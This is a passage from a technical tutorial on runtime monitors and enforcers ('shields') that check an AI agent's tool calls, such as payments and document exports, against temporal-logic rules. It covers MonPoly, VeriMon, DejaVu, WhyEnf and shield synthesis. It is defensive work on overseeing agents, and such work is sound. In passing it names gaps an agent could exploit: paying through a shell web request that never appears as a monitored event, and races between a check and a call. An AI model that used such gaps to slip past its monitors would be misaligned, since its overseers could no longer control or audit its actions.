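| approve("ACME"), pay("Acme Ltd", 500) | P2 | broken | holds |
| pay("ACME", 500), pay("Acme Ltd", 500) | no payee receives two payments | holds | broken |

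Someone will probably complain about the false refusal under P2, but the missed double payment causes no alarm. The same problem arises when one tool writes an identifier as the number 17 and another writes it as the text "017". Typical signs are a table with more payees than the company has suppliers, and refused payments to names that closely resemble approved ones.

The monitor should therefore convert every name to a unique identifier, such as a supplier number from the company's records, before it looks up a binding. The payment tool must use the same identifier, or the monitor may check one payee while the tool pays another. Matching names by similarity is risky because it can merge two suppliers into one slice. Under P2, an approval for one would then permit payments to the other.

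## Monitoring rules with quantifiers and time limits

P4 allows export(d, a) only if some owner of document d consented to address a within the preceding 24 hours. In a quantified event automaton, the quantifier "there exists an owner" must come before the whole automaton. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) allows it inside the rule, so each export can rely on a different owner. MFOTL's temporal operators can also have time limits. Satisfiability of MFOTL formulas is undecidable in general, but monitoring does not require deciding satisfiability.

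### The logic

An MFOTL trace is a sequence of time points, numbered from 0. Each time point i has a finite set of events and a timestamp τᵢ. Timestamps are whole numbers and never decrease from one time point to the next. A formula uses "and", "or", "not", quantifiers and temporal operators to combine events such as consent(u, a) and comparisons such as m > 1,000.

The central operator is "since". The formula φ S≤c ψ holds at time point i if some time point j, no later than i, meets three conditions:

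- ψ holds at j.
- φ holds at every time point after j, up to and including i.
- The elapsed time τᵢ − τⱼ is at most c.

The formula F⁻¹≤c ψ drops the second condition, so it means that ψ holds now or held at most c time units ago. Without "≤c", either operator reaches back to the start of the trace. Time limits can also have a lower bound, as in "at least eight days ago". "Until" and "eventually" work the same way in the other direction. With timestamps in hours, the three rules that depend on earlier calls become:

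- P2: G ∀x ∀m (pay(x, m) → F⁻¹ approve(x))
- P3: G ∀x ∀m (pay(x, m) → (¬∃y lookup(y)) S lookup(x))
- P4: G ∀d ∀a (export(d, a) → ∃u (owns(u, d) ∧ F⁻¹≤24 consent(u, a)))

The relation owns(u, d) can come from the company's records, or the monitor can derive it from events as (¬release(u, d)) S acquire(u, d). Its position in the formula can change the verdict. Suppose Ann consents at hour 0, hands the document to Bob at hour 10, and the agent exports it at hour 20. The formula above forbids the export, because Ann no longer owns the document. If owns is inside the time-limited operator, as in F⁻¹≤24 ∃u (owns(u, d) ∧ consent(u, a)), the export is allowed, because Ann owned the document when she consented. The English wording of P4 fits both versions, so whoever formalises it has to choose one.

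### Monitoring with tables

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, describe the algorithm used in MonPoly, a monitoring tool that began at ETH Zurich. The monitor evaluates the negation of a rule, without the leading "always" and "for all", so the values that satisfy the formula are the violations. For P4, it evaluates:

export(d, a) ∧ ¬∃u (owns(u, d) ∧ F⁻¹≤24 consent(u, a))

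At each time point, the monitor computes a finite table for every subformula, with one row for each combination of values that satisfies it. It starts with single events and works outwards, using standard database operations:

- "And" becomes a join, which combines rows that agree on their shared variables.
- "And not" becomes an antijoin, which keeps the rows of one table that have no match in the other.
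- "Or" becomes a union of two tables.
- "There exists u" removes the column for u.

Only the temporal operators need memory between time points. For φ S≤c ψ, the monitor stores a list of tables, each with the timestamp at which its rows first satisfied ψ. It updates the list in three steps:

1. It drops every table older than c.
2. It removes the rows that do not satisfy φ at the new time point.
3. It adds a table of the rows that satisfy ψ now.

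The union of these tables is the current result. For F⁻¹≤c there is no φ to check, so the monitor skips the second step.

Suppose that Ann and Bob own document 5 and Dan owns document 6. The monitor then processes four events as follows:

| Hour | Event | Stored consents | Exports permitted now | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent(ann, auditor) | (ann, auditor), hour 0 | (5, auditor) | none |
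| 20 | export(5, auditor) | (ann, auditor), hour 0 | (5, auditor) | none |
| 22 | consent(dan, auditor) | (ann, auditor), hour 0; (dan, auditor), hour 22 | (5, auditor), (6, auditor) | none |
| 30 | export(5, auditor) | (dan, auditor), hour 22 | (6, auditor) | (5, auditor) |

The monitor computes the fourth column by joining the stored consents with the ownership table on u and then removing u. At hour 20, the export has a match in this column, so the antijoin leaves nothing. By hour 30, Ann's consent is 30 hours old and the monitor has dropped it. Dan's consent is recent enough, but he owns a different document. The export therefore has no match, and the monitor reports the violation with the document and address.

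Events at the same time point have no order. If a log assigns the same time point to an export and a consent given just after it, the export counts as permitted. A shield should therefore give every call its own time point.

Basin and colleagues also add sums, counts and averages to the logic, so it can express rules such as a limit of 10,000 on each user's withdrawals within 31 days. These operations can give wrong totals because the tables are sets, which hold each row only once. In one of the paper's examples, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 on day 5 and another 3 on day 8. A simple formula gives a total of 12 instead of 15, because the second withdrawal of 3 produces a row that already exists. Including each withdrawal's timestamp in the formula makes the rows different and corrects the total. If two equal withdrawals can share a timestamp, the formula also needs the number of the time point.

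### The safe-range restriction

The algorithm works only if every table is finite. Suppose someone writes the violation of P2 as "a payment to x, and x has never had an approval". If G⁻¹ means "now and at every earlier time point", the formula is:

pay(x, m) ∧ G⁻¹ ¬approve(x)

The second part is true of every payee without an approval, including infinitely many who never appear in the trace, so the monitor cannot build its table. An equivalent formula avoids the problem:

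pay(x, m) ∧ ¬F⁻¹ approve(x)

Now the monitor needs only tables of current payments and approved payees, and an antijoin finds the violations. The safe-range restriction from database theory rules out formulas like the first one. Roughly, every variable must get its values from a finite table before a negation or comparison uses it. For example, pay(x, m) ∧ m > 1,000 is acceptable because pay(x, m) supplies the values of m, but m > 1,000 alone is not. Products are also acceptable when both factors already have values.

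Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that MonPoly checks the restriction before monitoring starts and prints the subformula that breaks it. The tool can repair some formulas automatically by removing double negations and replacing operators such as G⁻¹. Others need a person. For example, the quantifier in P4 might end up in the wrong place:

export(d, a) ∧ ¬(owns(u, d) ∧ F⁻¹≤24 consent(u, a))

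Here u is a free variable, and any name that does not belong to a consenting owner satisfies the formula. Infinitely many such names exist, even when Ann's consent makes the export legal. The rule's author has to put ∃u directly after the negation, which gives the formula that the monitor evaluated above. This repair changes the formula's meaning to the intended one, so an automatic tool that preserves meaning could not have made it. Basin and colleagues describe the same mistake in a rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days.

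The restriction also excludes some harmless formulas. According to the 2015 paper by Basin and colleagues, (x = y) S p(x, y) always has a finite table but lies outside their fragment. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) mentions a more general approach for database queries that translates any query into two safe ones. If the second holds, the original query has infinitely many answers. Otherwise, the first gives the right answer. Another version of MonPoly's algorithm represents infinite sets by automata and needs no restriction, but it is orders of magnitude less efficient.

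### DejaVu and VeriMon

DejaVu is a monitor for first-order temporal logic with past operators only. It allows negation anywhere because it stores sets of values as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compact graphs of tests on bits, rather than as tables. DejaVu numbers the values in the order they appear and writes each number in binary, so a set of values becomes a true-or-false function of a few bits that a BDD can represent. One bit pattern stands for all the values that have not appeared yet.

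With three bits, for instance, 000 might stand for payee 17, 001 for payee 42, and 111 for every payee not seen so far. After approvals of 17 and 42, the set of payees without an approval includes 111, and therefore the unseen payee 99. This encoding is a finite quotient that changes during the session, with one class for each observed value and one shared by all the others. It is exact for rules that test only whether values are equal, but a rule that compares amounts by size could not treat all unseen amounts alike.

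*Reelay* (2026), which presents a competing monitor, reports that DejaVu averaged 19.5, 3.8 and 13.4 microseconds per message on three benchmarks without time limits, or roughly 50,000 to 260,000 messages per second. Reelay, which uses the same BDD technique, averaged 15.1, 1.0 and 9.6 microseconds. DejaVu's extension for time limits timed out on both benchmarks that had them. These results suggest that DejaVu is better suited to P2 than to P4, but independent measurements would be more convincing because these come from a rival tool's developers.

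VeriMon uses tables, as MonPoly does, but has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof, and generated the monitor's code from it. On a formula with past and future operators, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second and MonPoly 23,000. In tests on random inputs, Schneider and colleagues found cases where MonPoly and DejaVu deviated from the logic's standard definition. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used both VeriMon and DejaVu to cross-check MonPoly's results on recorded agent traces.

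| | MonPoly | VeriMon | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | tables | tables | BDDs |
| Negation | restricted | restricted | unrestricted |
| Future operators | with an upper time limit | with an upper time limit | none |
| Machine-checked proof | no | yes | no |

The proof covers VeriMon's core algorithm but not the code that reads formulas and logs, which comes from MonPoly. The proof also depends on the definitions being right. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues describe a faster version in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*. It adds sums, averages and regular expressions, and it helped them find further bugs in MonPoly. The online record for *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* lists an October 2021 correction to how it calculated medians. The logic's definition and the algorithm use the same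 function to calculate such values, so the proof could not have exposed an error in that function.

### Time and memory

At each time point, the monitor updates the table of every subformula, so the time this takes depends on the number of subformulas and, above all, on the size of their tables. If n different values have appeared, a table with k columns can have up to nᵏ rows. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) proves a polynomial bound on the monitor's memory for a restricted class of formulas. For a fixed formula, memory therefore grows polynomially with the number of values seen, but the exponent can be too high to be practical.

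The way someone writes a rule can matter as much as the rule itself. Suppose again that an export requires a cleared document and a verified address. The formula

export(d, a) ∧ ¬(F⁻¹ clear(d) ∧ F⁻¹ verify(a))

first combines every cleared document with every verified address, as slicing does for the unsplit rule. An equivalent formula never builds this table:

(export(d, a) ∧ ¬F⁻¹ clear(d)) ∨ (export(d, a) ∧ ¬F⁻¹ verify(a))

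The 2015 paper by Basin and colleagues shows how table size affects running time. They timed MonPoly on synthetic logs in which 500 users each made about five withdrawals a day for 2,000 days. Checking the 31-day limit on withdrawals took 48 seconds, or about 100,000 withdrawals per second. PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, took 1,650 seconds for the same check. A rule about withdrawals of at least twice the user's average took MonPoly 395 seconds with only 100 users, because checking that rule involves joining much larger tables. MonPoly used less than 50 MB of memory for each rule, however many days the log covered.

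Memory stayed level in these tests because old withdrawals dropped out of the time window. P2 has no window, so an approval from the first minute of a session can still justify a payment a year later. The monitor doesn't need the approvals' timestamps, so a single table for F⁻¹ approve(x) is enough, but that table must keep every approved payee. With 50 new approvals an hour, the table would reach 438,000 rows after a year. If approvals expired after 30 days, it would level off at about 36,000. Adding an expiry changes the rule, but many companies would want approvals to expire anyway.

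A table can stay small without a time limit if later events remove its rows. P3 has no time limit, but its table never has more than one row when lookups occur one at a time, because each new lookup removes the previous result. Similarly, revoking a payee's approval removes that payee from the table for (¬revoke(x)) S approve(x). Nothing removes rows from the table for F⁻¹ approve(x), so that table grows without limit.

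Conversely, a time limit bounds memory only if the number of events within the window is also limited. P4's table of consents has about 1,200 rows at 50 consents an hour and about 12,000 at 500. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) shows that MonPoly scales badly in a deliberately extreme case, because it stores every occurrence within the window. On more typical rules, its running time hardly changed with the length of the window. For P4, a monitor could keep only the latest consent from each owner to each address, since older ones expire sooner. The alternative version of P4, which checks ownership at the time of consent, may need far more memory, because if Ann owns 1,000 documents, each of her consents adds 1,000 rows instead of one.

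Several computers can share the work of checking recorded logs. Basin and colleagues' 2017 tool paper mentions a study with Google in which MonPoly checked two years of logs with more than 26 billion events. The logs were split into slices, and a separate copy of MonPoly ran on each.

### Future operators delay the verdict

Some rules concern what happens after a call. For example, the agent might have to unlock every locked record within two hours. With F for "eventually", the violation is:

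lock(r) ∧ ¬F≤2 unlock(r)

The following trace adapts an example from Schneider and colleagues:

| Hour | Events | Monitor's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock(5), lock(6) | none |
| 2 | unlock(5) | none |
| 5 | unlock(6) | violation at hour 1 for record 6 |

The deadline for record 6 passes after hour 3, but the monitor gets the time only from events, so it cannot report the violation until the next event arrives at hour 5. A program can shorten this delay by sending the monitor regular time points without events. Some delay remains, because nobody can know at hour 1 whether the agent will unlock the record in time.

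This makes future operators awkward for a shield that must decide before a tool runs. To wait for the verdict on lock(6), the shield would have to hold the call for hours, and the agent cannot unlock a record it hasn't locked yet. Such a shield should therefore use only past operators, as the formulas for P2, P3 and P4 do. Separate monitors can check the deadlines and alert someone.

The two kinds of rule also need separate formulas. If a single formula joins P1 and the unlocking deadline with "or" to catch violations of either, the monitor must evaluate both parts before it can output a result for a time point. It would then report a payment of 1,200 only after the two-hour window had passed, although the payment broke P1 immediately. VeriMon's proof permits this delay because it guarantees only that the monitor eventually reports every violation that has become certain.

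MonPoly and VeriMon reject "eventually" without a time limit, since the monitor might wait forever. P6 has no fixed deadline, only the end of the session. For a finished log, the rule can use a time limit longer than the session. By default, MonPoly adds a final time point far in the future, which settles all open deadlines on the assumption that nothing else happens. During a live session, this method may give no verdict on P6 until the session ends.

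### Choosing between formulas and slices

Slicing works better when each binding's own events are enough to decide the rule, particularly when those events must follow a complicated order. MFOTL works better when the rule links identifiers through a third value, requires that some suitable value exists for each call, or depends on elapsed time.

Suppose every second payment to a payee needs a review after the payment before it. With slicing, this takes a small automaton for each payee:

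1. From the initial state, a payment leads to "review needed".
2. From "review needed", a review leads to "reviewed", and a payment breaks the rule.
3. From "reviewed", a payment leads back to the initial state.

All other events leave the state unchanged. The monitor can delete a payee's entry whenever the automaton returns to its initial state. MFOTL needs counting operations to express this rule, because it cannot otherwise distinguish odd from even numbers of payments. A formula could then count all earlier payments to each payee, but the monitor would have to keep a record of every payment or use a special optimisation. The regular expressions in VeriMon's later version can also express such patterns.

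MFOTL suits P4 because the formula directly expresses the link between document, owner and address, and the monitor can delete a consent once the time limit has passed.

The two methods differ little on P2, since both store the approved payees and check each payment against them. Slicing may be faster on simple rules, since MarQ checked resource requests and releases far faster than MonPoly did.

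## Blocking a call at the last moment, and when that is too late

To block a violating call, a monitor tests the trace as it would look with that call added, before the tool runs:

1. The agent proposes a call c after the trace t.
2. The monitor works out its verdict on t followed by c, using a copy of its memory.
3. If c would break a rule for good, the shield discards the copy and returns a refusal to the agent.
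4. Otherwise the tool runs, the monitor keeps the copy, and the tool's result joins the trace.

On the example trace, this procedure refuses pay(42, 1200) and pay(99, 50) and allows the other four calls. It works with any of the monitors described so far and doesn't require solving a game. But it checks only one call at a time, and for some rules, waiting until the last moment to block a call is too late.

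### Which rules blocking can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it just before a violation. Such a mechanism has no information about the program's future steps or its other possible runs. He showed that it can enforce only safety rules, whose violations occur after finitely many steps and can't be undone by any later step. Whether a run obeys such a rule must also depend on that run alone.

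P1 to P4 are safety rules, but a ban on leaking information is not, because whether a message reveals a salary depends partly on what the agent would have written if the salary had been different.

Such a mechanism still cannot enforce some safety rules. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation shows up after a finite time, but the mechanism cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing even when the program is halted. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting the program prevents a violation.

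Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turn this observation into an exact condition. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the mechanism can prevent, and only-observable ones, such as clock ticks. Provided that an algorithm can recognise which finite traces are possible at all, a mechanism can enforce a rule exactly when:

- every violating trace has a beginning that does not end in an only-observable action and that no continuation can make lawful;
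- an algorithm can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of a lawful one;
- the empty trace is lawful.

One of their examples forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The mechanism cannot prevent the failure, but it can refuse the logins. Another example requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A clock tick completes the violation of this rule, and a delivery could still have satisfied the rule just before that tick, so the first condition fails.

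Checking enforceability is PSPACE-complete for rules in LTL and for rules given as finite automata. Adding time limits to LTL raises the worst case to exponential memory. These results assume a finite set of basic statements, so they do not cover rules about arbitrary payees.

### Suppressing and causing calls

*Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) studies enforcers for rules with data values that can both suppress and cause actions. Its tool, EnfPoly, reacts to events as they arrive. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) adds WhyEnf, a tool that can also act when no event arrives, for instance because a deadline is about to pass.

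WhyEnf sorts event names into three groups: suppressible events, which the enforcer can prevent; causable events, which it can trigger; and observable events, which it can only watch. For an agent, pay and export would usually be suppressible, a notification could be causable, and bank fees are only observable. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) explains that the groups depend on what the system does and how it connects to the enforcer.

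Before a session starts, WhyEnf checks whether a formula belongs to a fragment of MFOTL that it can enforce. The check works through the formula's structure. Under P2, pay(x, m) implies an earlier or simultaneous approve(x). An enforcer can make an implication true by making its left side false, so P2 passes if pay is suppressible. It would also pass if approve were causable, but then the enforcer could satisfy P2 by approving every payee itself. The formula permits this, so the person who declares the groups has to rule it out.

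The tool handles deadlines by tracking how much time is left to meet each obligation. In one example, a user asks on day 10 for some data to be deleted, and the rule allows 30 days. The enforcer records the obligation and reduces the remaining time with each clock tick. If the data has not been deleted by day 40, the enforcer triggers the deletion just before the next tick. This works only if the time between ticks exceeds the combined delays of the system, the enforcer and the communication between them.

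No checker can accept exactly the enforceable formulas, because enforceability in MFOTL is undecidable. If a formula is about the first time point of a trace, and the enforcer can neither suppress nor cause any event in the formula, then the formula is enforceable exactly when every trace satisfies it. Such a formula can be any statement of first-order logic about finite tables, and no algorithm can decide whether such a statement always holds. A syntactic fragment avoids this problem by rejecting some enforceable formulas.

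Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), extended the fragment with functions, sums, counts and similar operations. Functions can make an enforcer that causes events run forever. For example, if every invoice n required an invoice n + 1, an enforcer that can create invoices would never finish. The new tool, EnfGuard, therefore restricts how functions may supply the arguments of caused events.

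They compared the three tools on 39 policies. The latencies below are for a privacy rule much like P2, which allows the use of personal data only with a legal ground or consent that the user has not revoked. Each tool ran at the highest tested speed it could keep up with.

| Tool | Policies supported | Events per second | Average latency | Maximum latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnfPoly | 7 | 6,480 | 0.17 ms | 1 ms |
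| WhyEnf | 17 | 101 | 7.6 ms | 30 ms |
| EnfGuard | 39 | 1,619 | 0.39 ms | 2 ms |

EnfGuard's maximum latency stayed below 20 milliseconds for most policies. It exceeded 100 milliseconds for four, reaching 392 for a fraud rule that aggregates many transactions, and EnfGuard could not enforce another policy in real time. For an agent, correctness matters more than these delays. WhyEnf's algorithm has a soundness proof, but the tool still gave wrong results on test cases for two of the policies, so a builder should also test the implementation.

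All of this also depends on the enforcer receiving the right events. If the agent has a shell, it may be able to pay someone through a web request that never appears as a `pay` event. Schneider notes the same problem with a rule against sending messages, since a system may offer many ways to send one. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) addresses how a system's concrete actions are linked to the events in its rules.

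### Leaving compliant behaviour unchanged

A shield that refuses every call satisfies P1 to P4 perfectly. An enforcer is sound if every trace it produces obeys the rules, and Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, call this a relatively weak requirement, because it sets no limit on how much the enforcer intervenes. They therefore also require transparency. In the version that Hublet and colleagues use, with E(σ) for the trace that results when the enforcer acts on σ, the two requirements are:

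- Soundness: E(σ) obeys the rules for every trace σ.
- Transparency: E(σ) = σ for every trace σ that already obeys the rules.

Both should hold whatever the agent does. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) includes this requirement in its definition because a monitor's designer has limited control over the system the monitor will run with. That reason is especially strong for a language model, because nobody can reliably predict its next call.

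Transparency is impossible for some rules. Suppose that after copying a document, the agent must either notify the owner at once or delete the copy at some later time. If the agent doesn't notify the owner, the enforcer cannot determine whether it will delete the copy. WhyEnf therefore sends the notification immediately, which satisfies the rule but also changes sessions in which the agent would have deleted the copy anyway. Hublet and colleagues prove that only safety rules can have a transparent enforcer.

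Transparency also doesn't specify what should happen to a call that breaks a rule. The definition allows refusing a payment of 1,200, reducing it to 1,000 or reducing it to 1.

### Refusing the call or changing an argument

A shield can refuse a forbidden call or replace one of its values. To replace a value, it treats that value as an unknown, keeps the other arguments fixed and queries an SMT solver for a value that satisfies every rule after the current trace. If the agent proposes pay(17, 1200) when P2 and P3 permit payments to 17, the shield looks for an amount m with 0 < m ≤ 1,000 that is as close to 1,200 as possible. Some solvers can minimise the distance directly. With other solvers, the shield can run a binary search over the distance, checking at each step whether a permitted amount lies within that distance of 1,200. This finds m = 1,000 after about eleven queries.

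Changing an argument makes sense only where a nearby value serves the same purpose. In the example trace, the agent proposes pay(42, 1200) when the latest lookup returned 17. No change to the amount can satisfy P3. If the solver may change the payee too, it finds pay(17, 1000), which obeys P1 to P3 but sends 1,000 to someone the agent never meant to pay. Identifiers, addresses and file paths should therefore stay fixed. Even reducing the amount can do harm, for example if a part payment counts as a default on an invoice.

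If the shield replaces a value, the monitor must record the call that actually ran, and the agent must be notified of the change. Otherwise the agent may report that it paid 1,200, or send the missing 200 in a second call.

WhyEnf and EnfGuard do not support replacement directly. Reducing a payment means suppressing one pay event and causing another, but neither tool allows the same event name to be both suppressible and causable. One workaround is to give the corrected payment its own name, such as pay_capped, but every other rule about payments then has to mention both names.

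The tools also choose values crudely when they cause an event. If a rule requires notifying some person without specifying whom, WhyEnf's algorithm fills in 0. Requiring this person to be a reviewer takes the formula out of the fragment, unless the enforcer can also cause someone to be a reviewer. A rule that notifies every known reviewer avoids the problem because the trace supplies the names.

A shield that refuses a call should give the reason, and perhaps the permitted range, so that the agent can propose another. Schneider considers a similar mechanism that notifies the program instead of halting it. Adding this option does not change which rules are enforceable, as long as the mechanism can still halt the program. Without halting, fewer rules would be enforceable, because some can leave a program with no acceptable next step.

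### P6 and the refused token

Under P6, the environment may refuse the token the agent needs to unlock a record. We assume a refusal is final. The table compares a shield that looks ahead with an enforcer that blocks a call only if it would permanently break a rule.

| Step | Event | Last-moment enforcer | Shield that looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent proposes lock(5) | permits it, because unlock(5) can still follow | refuses it, because the agent has no token for record 5 |
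| 2 | the agent requests a token for record 5 | permits it | permits it |
| 3 | the environment refuses the token | record 5 stays locked | record 5 is still unlocked |
| 4 | the agent proposes to end the session | no lawful option remains | permits it |

At step 4, the last-moment enforcer can let the session end, which breaks P6, or keep it open indefinitely with a record that nobody can unlock. Halting the agent is the standard remedy for a violation, but here it would violate P6. P6 is not a safety rule, because a session that stops right after lock(5) is unlawful even though a later unlock would have made it lawful. A mechanism of his kind would therefore have to forbid locking altogether.

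Letting the tool cause events does not solve the problem. Suppose the rule's author gives each unlock a two-hour deadline and declares unlock causable. The formula passes WhyEnf's check, and WhyEnf permits lock(5) and orders unlock(5) just before the deadline. But WhyEnf's soundness proof assumes that the system carries out every order, and without a token the unlock fails. If the author instead declares lock suppressible and unlock only observable, WhyEnf blocks every lock, because it can never prove at the time of the lock that an unlock will follow.

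The shield that looks ahead enforces an extra condition:

G ∀r (lock(r) → F⁻¹ token(r))

This formula refers only to the past, so an ordinary last-moment enforcer can apply it. If each token works only once, the right side becomes (¬unlock(r)) S token(r), which requires a token that the agent has not yet used. If the token is still valid when the agent tries to end the session, the shield can also issue the unlock itself. But if tokens can expire while a record is locked, the original problem returns.

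Under this condition, the shield also refuses the lock in sessions where the agent would have locked the record, then received the token and unlocked the record in time. The shield is therefore not transparent for P6, but any enforcer that permitted the lock in those sessions would also have permitted it in the session where the environment refuses the token.

### A test for whether a shield needs lookahead

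Blocking a call at the last moment is enough unless a result from the environment can turn a lawful trace into one that cannot be completed lawfully. "Result" here includes anything the agent does not control, such as a fee, a passing deadline or a session timeout.

If the answer is no, blocking is enough and the builder can skip synthesis. The empty trace has a lawful completion as long as the rules do not contradict each other. The environment cannot make lawful completion impossible, and the shield blocks any call that would, so a lawful completion exists at every point. If a rule imposes a duty, the shield may still have to make the agent carry it out.

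Blocking a call at the last moment is never too late if every lawful trace stays lawful when the agent makes no further calls, whatever the environment does. In that case, stopping is always a lawful completion.

| Rule | What the environment can do | Can it ruin a lawful trace? | What the shield needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | report that a payment failed | no | blocking |
| P2 | refuse to carry out an approval | no, the agent can refrain from paying | blocking |
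| P3 | return a different payee | no, this only changes which payment may come next | blocking |
| P4 | let a consent expire or change a document's owner | no, nothing obliges the agent to export | blocking |
| P5 | add a fee of up to 20 after a payment | yes, a total of 1,990 can become 2,010 | lookahead |
| P6 | refuse the token for a locked record | yes, the agent can no longer unlock it | lookahead |

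The answers for P3 and P4 assume that nothing relevant changes between the check and the call. If the agent runs a lookup and a payment in parallel, the lookup may return 42 just after the shield permits a payment to 17. A consent can also expire in that gap. WhyEnf's model also requires the enforcer to receive events in the order they happen and to keep up with them. A shield can meet these requirements by handling calls one at a time and leaving a small margin before each deadline.

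The builder has to apply the test to all the rules together, because two rules that each pass can fail in combination. Suppose the agent must pay every accepted invoice before the session ends, and can always make a payment. This duty and P2 each pass the test alone. But if a person decides on approvals, the agent may accept an invoice from payee 63 and the person may then refuse to approve that payee. Paying would break P2 and not paying would break the duty, so the shield should have required the approval before letting the agent accept the invoice.

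## Computing a shield when rules compare values within one step

Blocking at the last moment fails when an answer from the environment can leave the agent without a lawful next step. Suppose that an agent makes one payment a day, possibly of 0, and that the bank reports a spending limit each morning, which may also be 0. Two rules apply:

- Each payment is at most that day's limit.
- On the day after a payment of more than 500, the agent pays more than 200.

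With a limit of 1,000, a payment of 600 breaks neither rule. But if the bank reports a limit of 150 the next morning, no amount satisfies both. The shield therefore has to refuse every payment over 500, although neither rule forbids them. If the bank guaranteed a limit of at least 201, the shield could allow these payments.

In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez and colleagues compute restrictions like this one automatically. At each step, the environment first chooses its values. The system, meaning the agent and its shield together, then chooses the values it controls. Temporal operators may link different steps, but each comparison may use values from one step only. With x for the limit and y for the payment, both rules fit this pattern:

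G(y ≤ x) ∧ G(y > 500 → X(y > 200))

The second rule concerns two days but tests each day's amount separately. A rule requiring tomorrow's payment to be at least half of today's would not fit, because it compares the two amounts. Of the six example rules, only P1 fits, since P2 to P6 relate values from different steps.

Rules that compare values only within one step can be translated into ordinary LTL. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* proves a related result, that on finite traces ordinary LTL can describe the true-or-false patterns of any formula that doesn't compare values between steps, but not those of every formula that does.

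### From comparisons to true-or-false variables

The main example of Rodríguez and colleagues has an integer x, which the environment chooses, and an integer y, which the system chooses:

G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

If x is below 10, y must exceed 9 in the next step. If x is at least 10, y must be at most x in the same step. The system can always satisfy both rules by choosing y = 10.

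Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023) introduced the translation, which they call Boolean abstraction, in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*. It replaces each literal (here, a basic comparison or its negation) with a true-or-false variable. The example needs three: s₀ for x < 10, s₁ for y > 9 and s₂ for y ≤ x. The condition x ≥ 10 is ¬s₀.

Replacing the literals is not enough, because the system could then set the variables in ways that no integers allow. Suppose the second rule required y < x instead of y ≤ x. The environment could play 9 and then 10, and no integer is both above 9 and below 10. Yet the translated rules would look easy to satisfy, since the system could always make s₁ and s₂ true. The translation therefore also has to record which combinations each x leaves open. It uses three definitions:

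- A choice makes each literal either true or false. Three literals give eight choices.
- A reaction is a set of choices. Eight choices give 256 reactions.
- A reaction is valid if, for some x, the system can produce every choice in the set and no others.

The original example has exactly three valid reactions, which divide the integers into three classes:

| Value of x | Choices open to the system |
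|---|---|
| at most 8 | y at least 10; y at most x; y above x but at most 9 |
| exactly 9 | y at least 10; y at most 9 |
| at least 10 | y at most 9; y from 10 to x; y above x |

The value 9 needs its own class because no integer is both above 9 and at most 9. Over the real numbers, values of x between 9 and 10 would form a fourth class, since y could then exceed 9 without exceeding x.

The algorithm finds the second class by using a solver to check whether there is an x for which some y is at least 10, some y is at most both 9 and x, and no y produces any of the other six choices. This condition is a formula of the form "there exist values such that, for all other values, ...". The method works for every theory in which an algorithm can decide such formulas. These theories include linear integer arithmetic and real arithmetic with products, but not equations between strings, even though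 an algorithm can decide whether such equations have a solution.

The translation then adds one environment variable for each class, exactly one of which must be true at every step. If e₂ stands for "x is 9", the translated formula includes this condition:

G(e₂ → ((s₀ ∧ s₁ ∧ ¬s₂) ∨ (s₀ ∧ ¬s₁ ∧ s₂)))

Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that the original rules are realizable exactly when the translated ones are (equi-realizability). Every move in the game over integers has a matching move in the true-or-false game that gives each literal the same truth value, and vice versa, so a strategy for one game yields a strategy for the other. Because realizability is decidable for ordinary LTL, it is also decidable for LTL modulo any theory that meets the condition.

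The method still relies on a finite quotient. *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (2023) describes its two parts, a partition of the environment's values and a partition of the system's responses. The minterms of the three literals are the choices that some pair of integers can produce, and here there are six. The classes of x also depend on which responses remain open. An algorithm computes the quotient, and the proof shows that the quotient is fine enough to decide realizability. It may still group together values whose differences matter outside the rules. For example, when x is at most 8, the shield treats y = 10 and y = 10,000,000 alike.

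### Two shields from one translation

Once an LTL synthesis tool has solved the translated game, three components can play the original one:

1. The partitioner finds the class of the current x.
2. The Boolean controller receives the class and selects a choice.
3. The provider finds a y that produces this choice for the current x.

For instance, if x is 15 and the controller selects "y from 10 to x", the provider can return any integer from 10 to 15.

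Rodríguez and colleagues build two kinds of shield from these components. The controller-based shield accepts the agent's y only if y makes the same literals true as the controller's choice. Otherwise, the provider replaces y. Such a shield would make the agent pointless in ordinary LTL, where the agent could only repeat the controller's output. With integers, many values can fit the controller's choice, so the agent can still select among them.

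The winning-region shield permits any choice after which the rules can still hold. In the example, it needs two states, "free" and "owed". In "free", it permits any y when x is below 10, and any y up to x when x is at least 10. In "owed", it also requires y to be at least 10. The next state is "owed" if x was below 10, and "free" otherwise.

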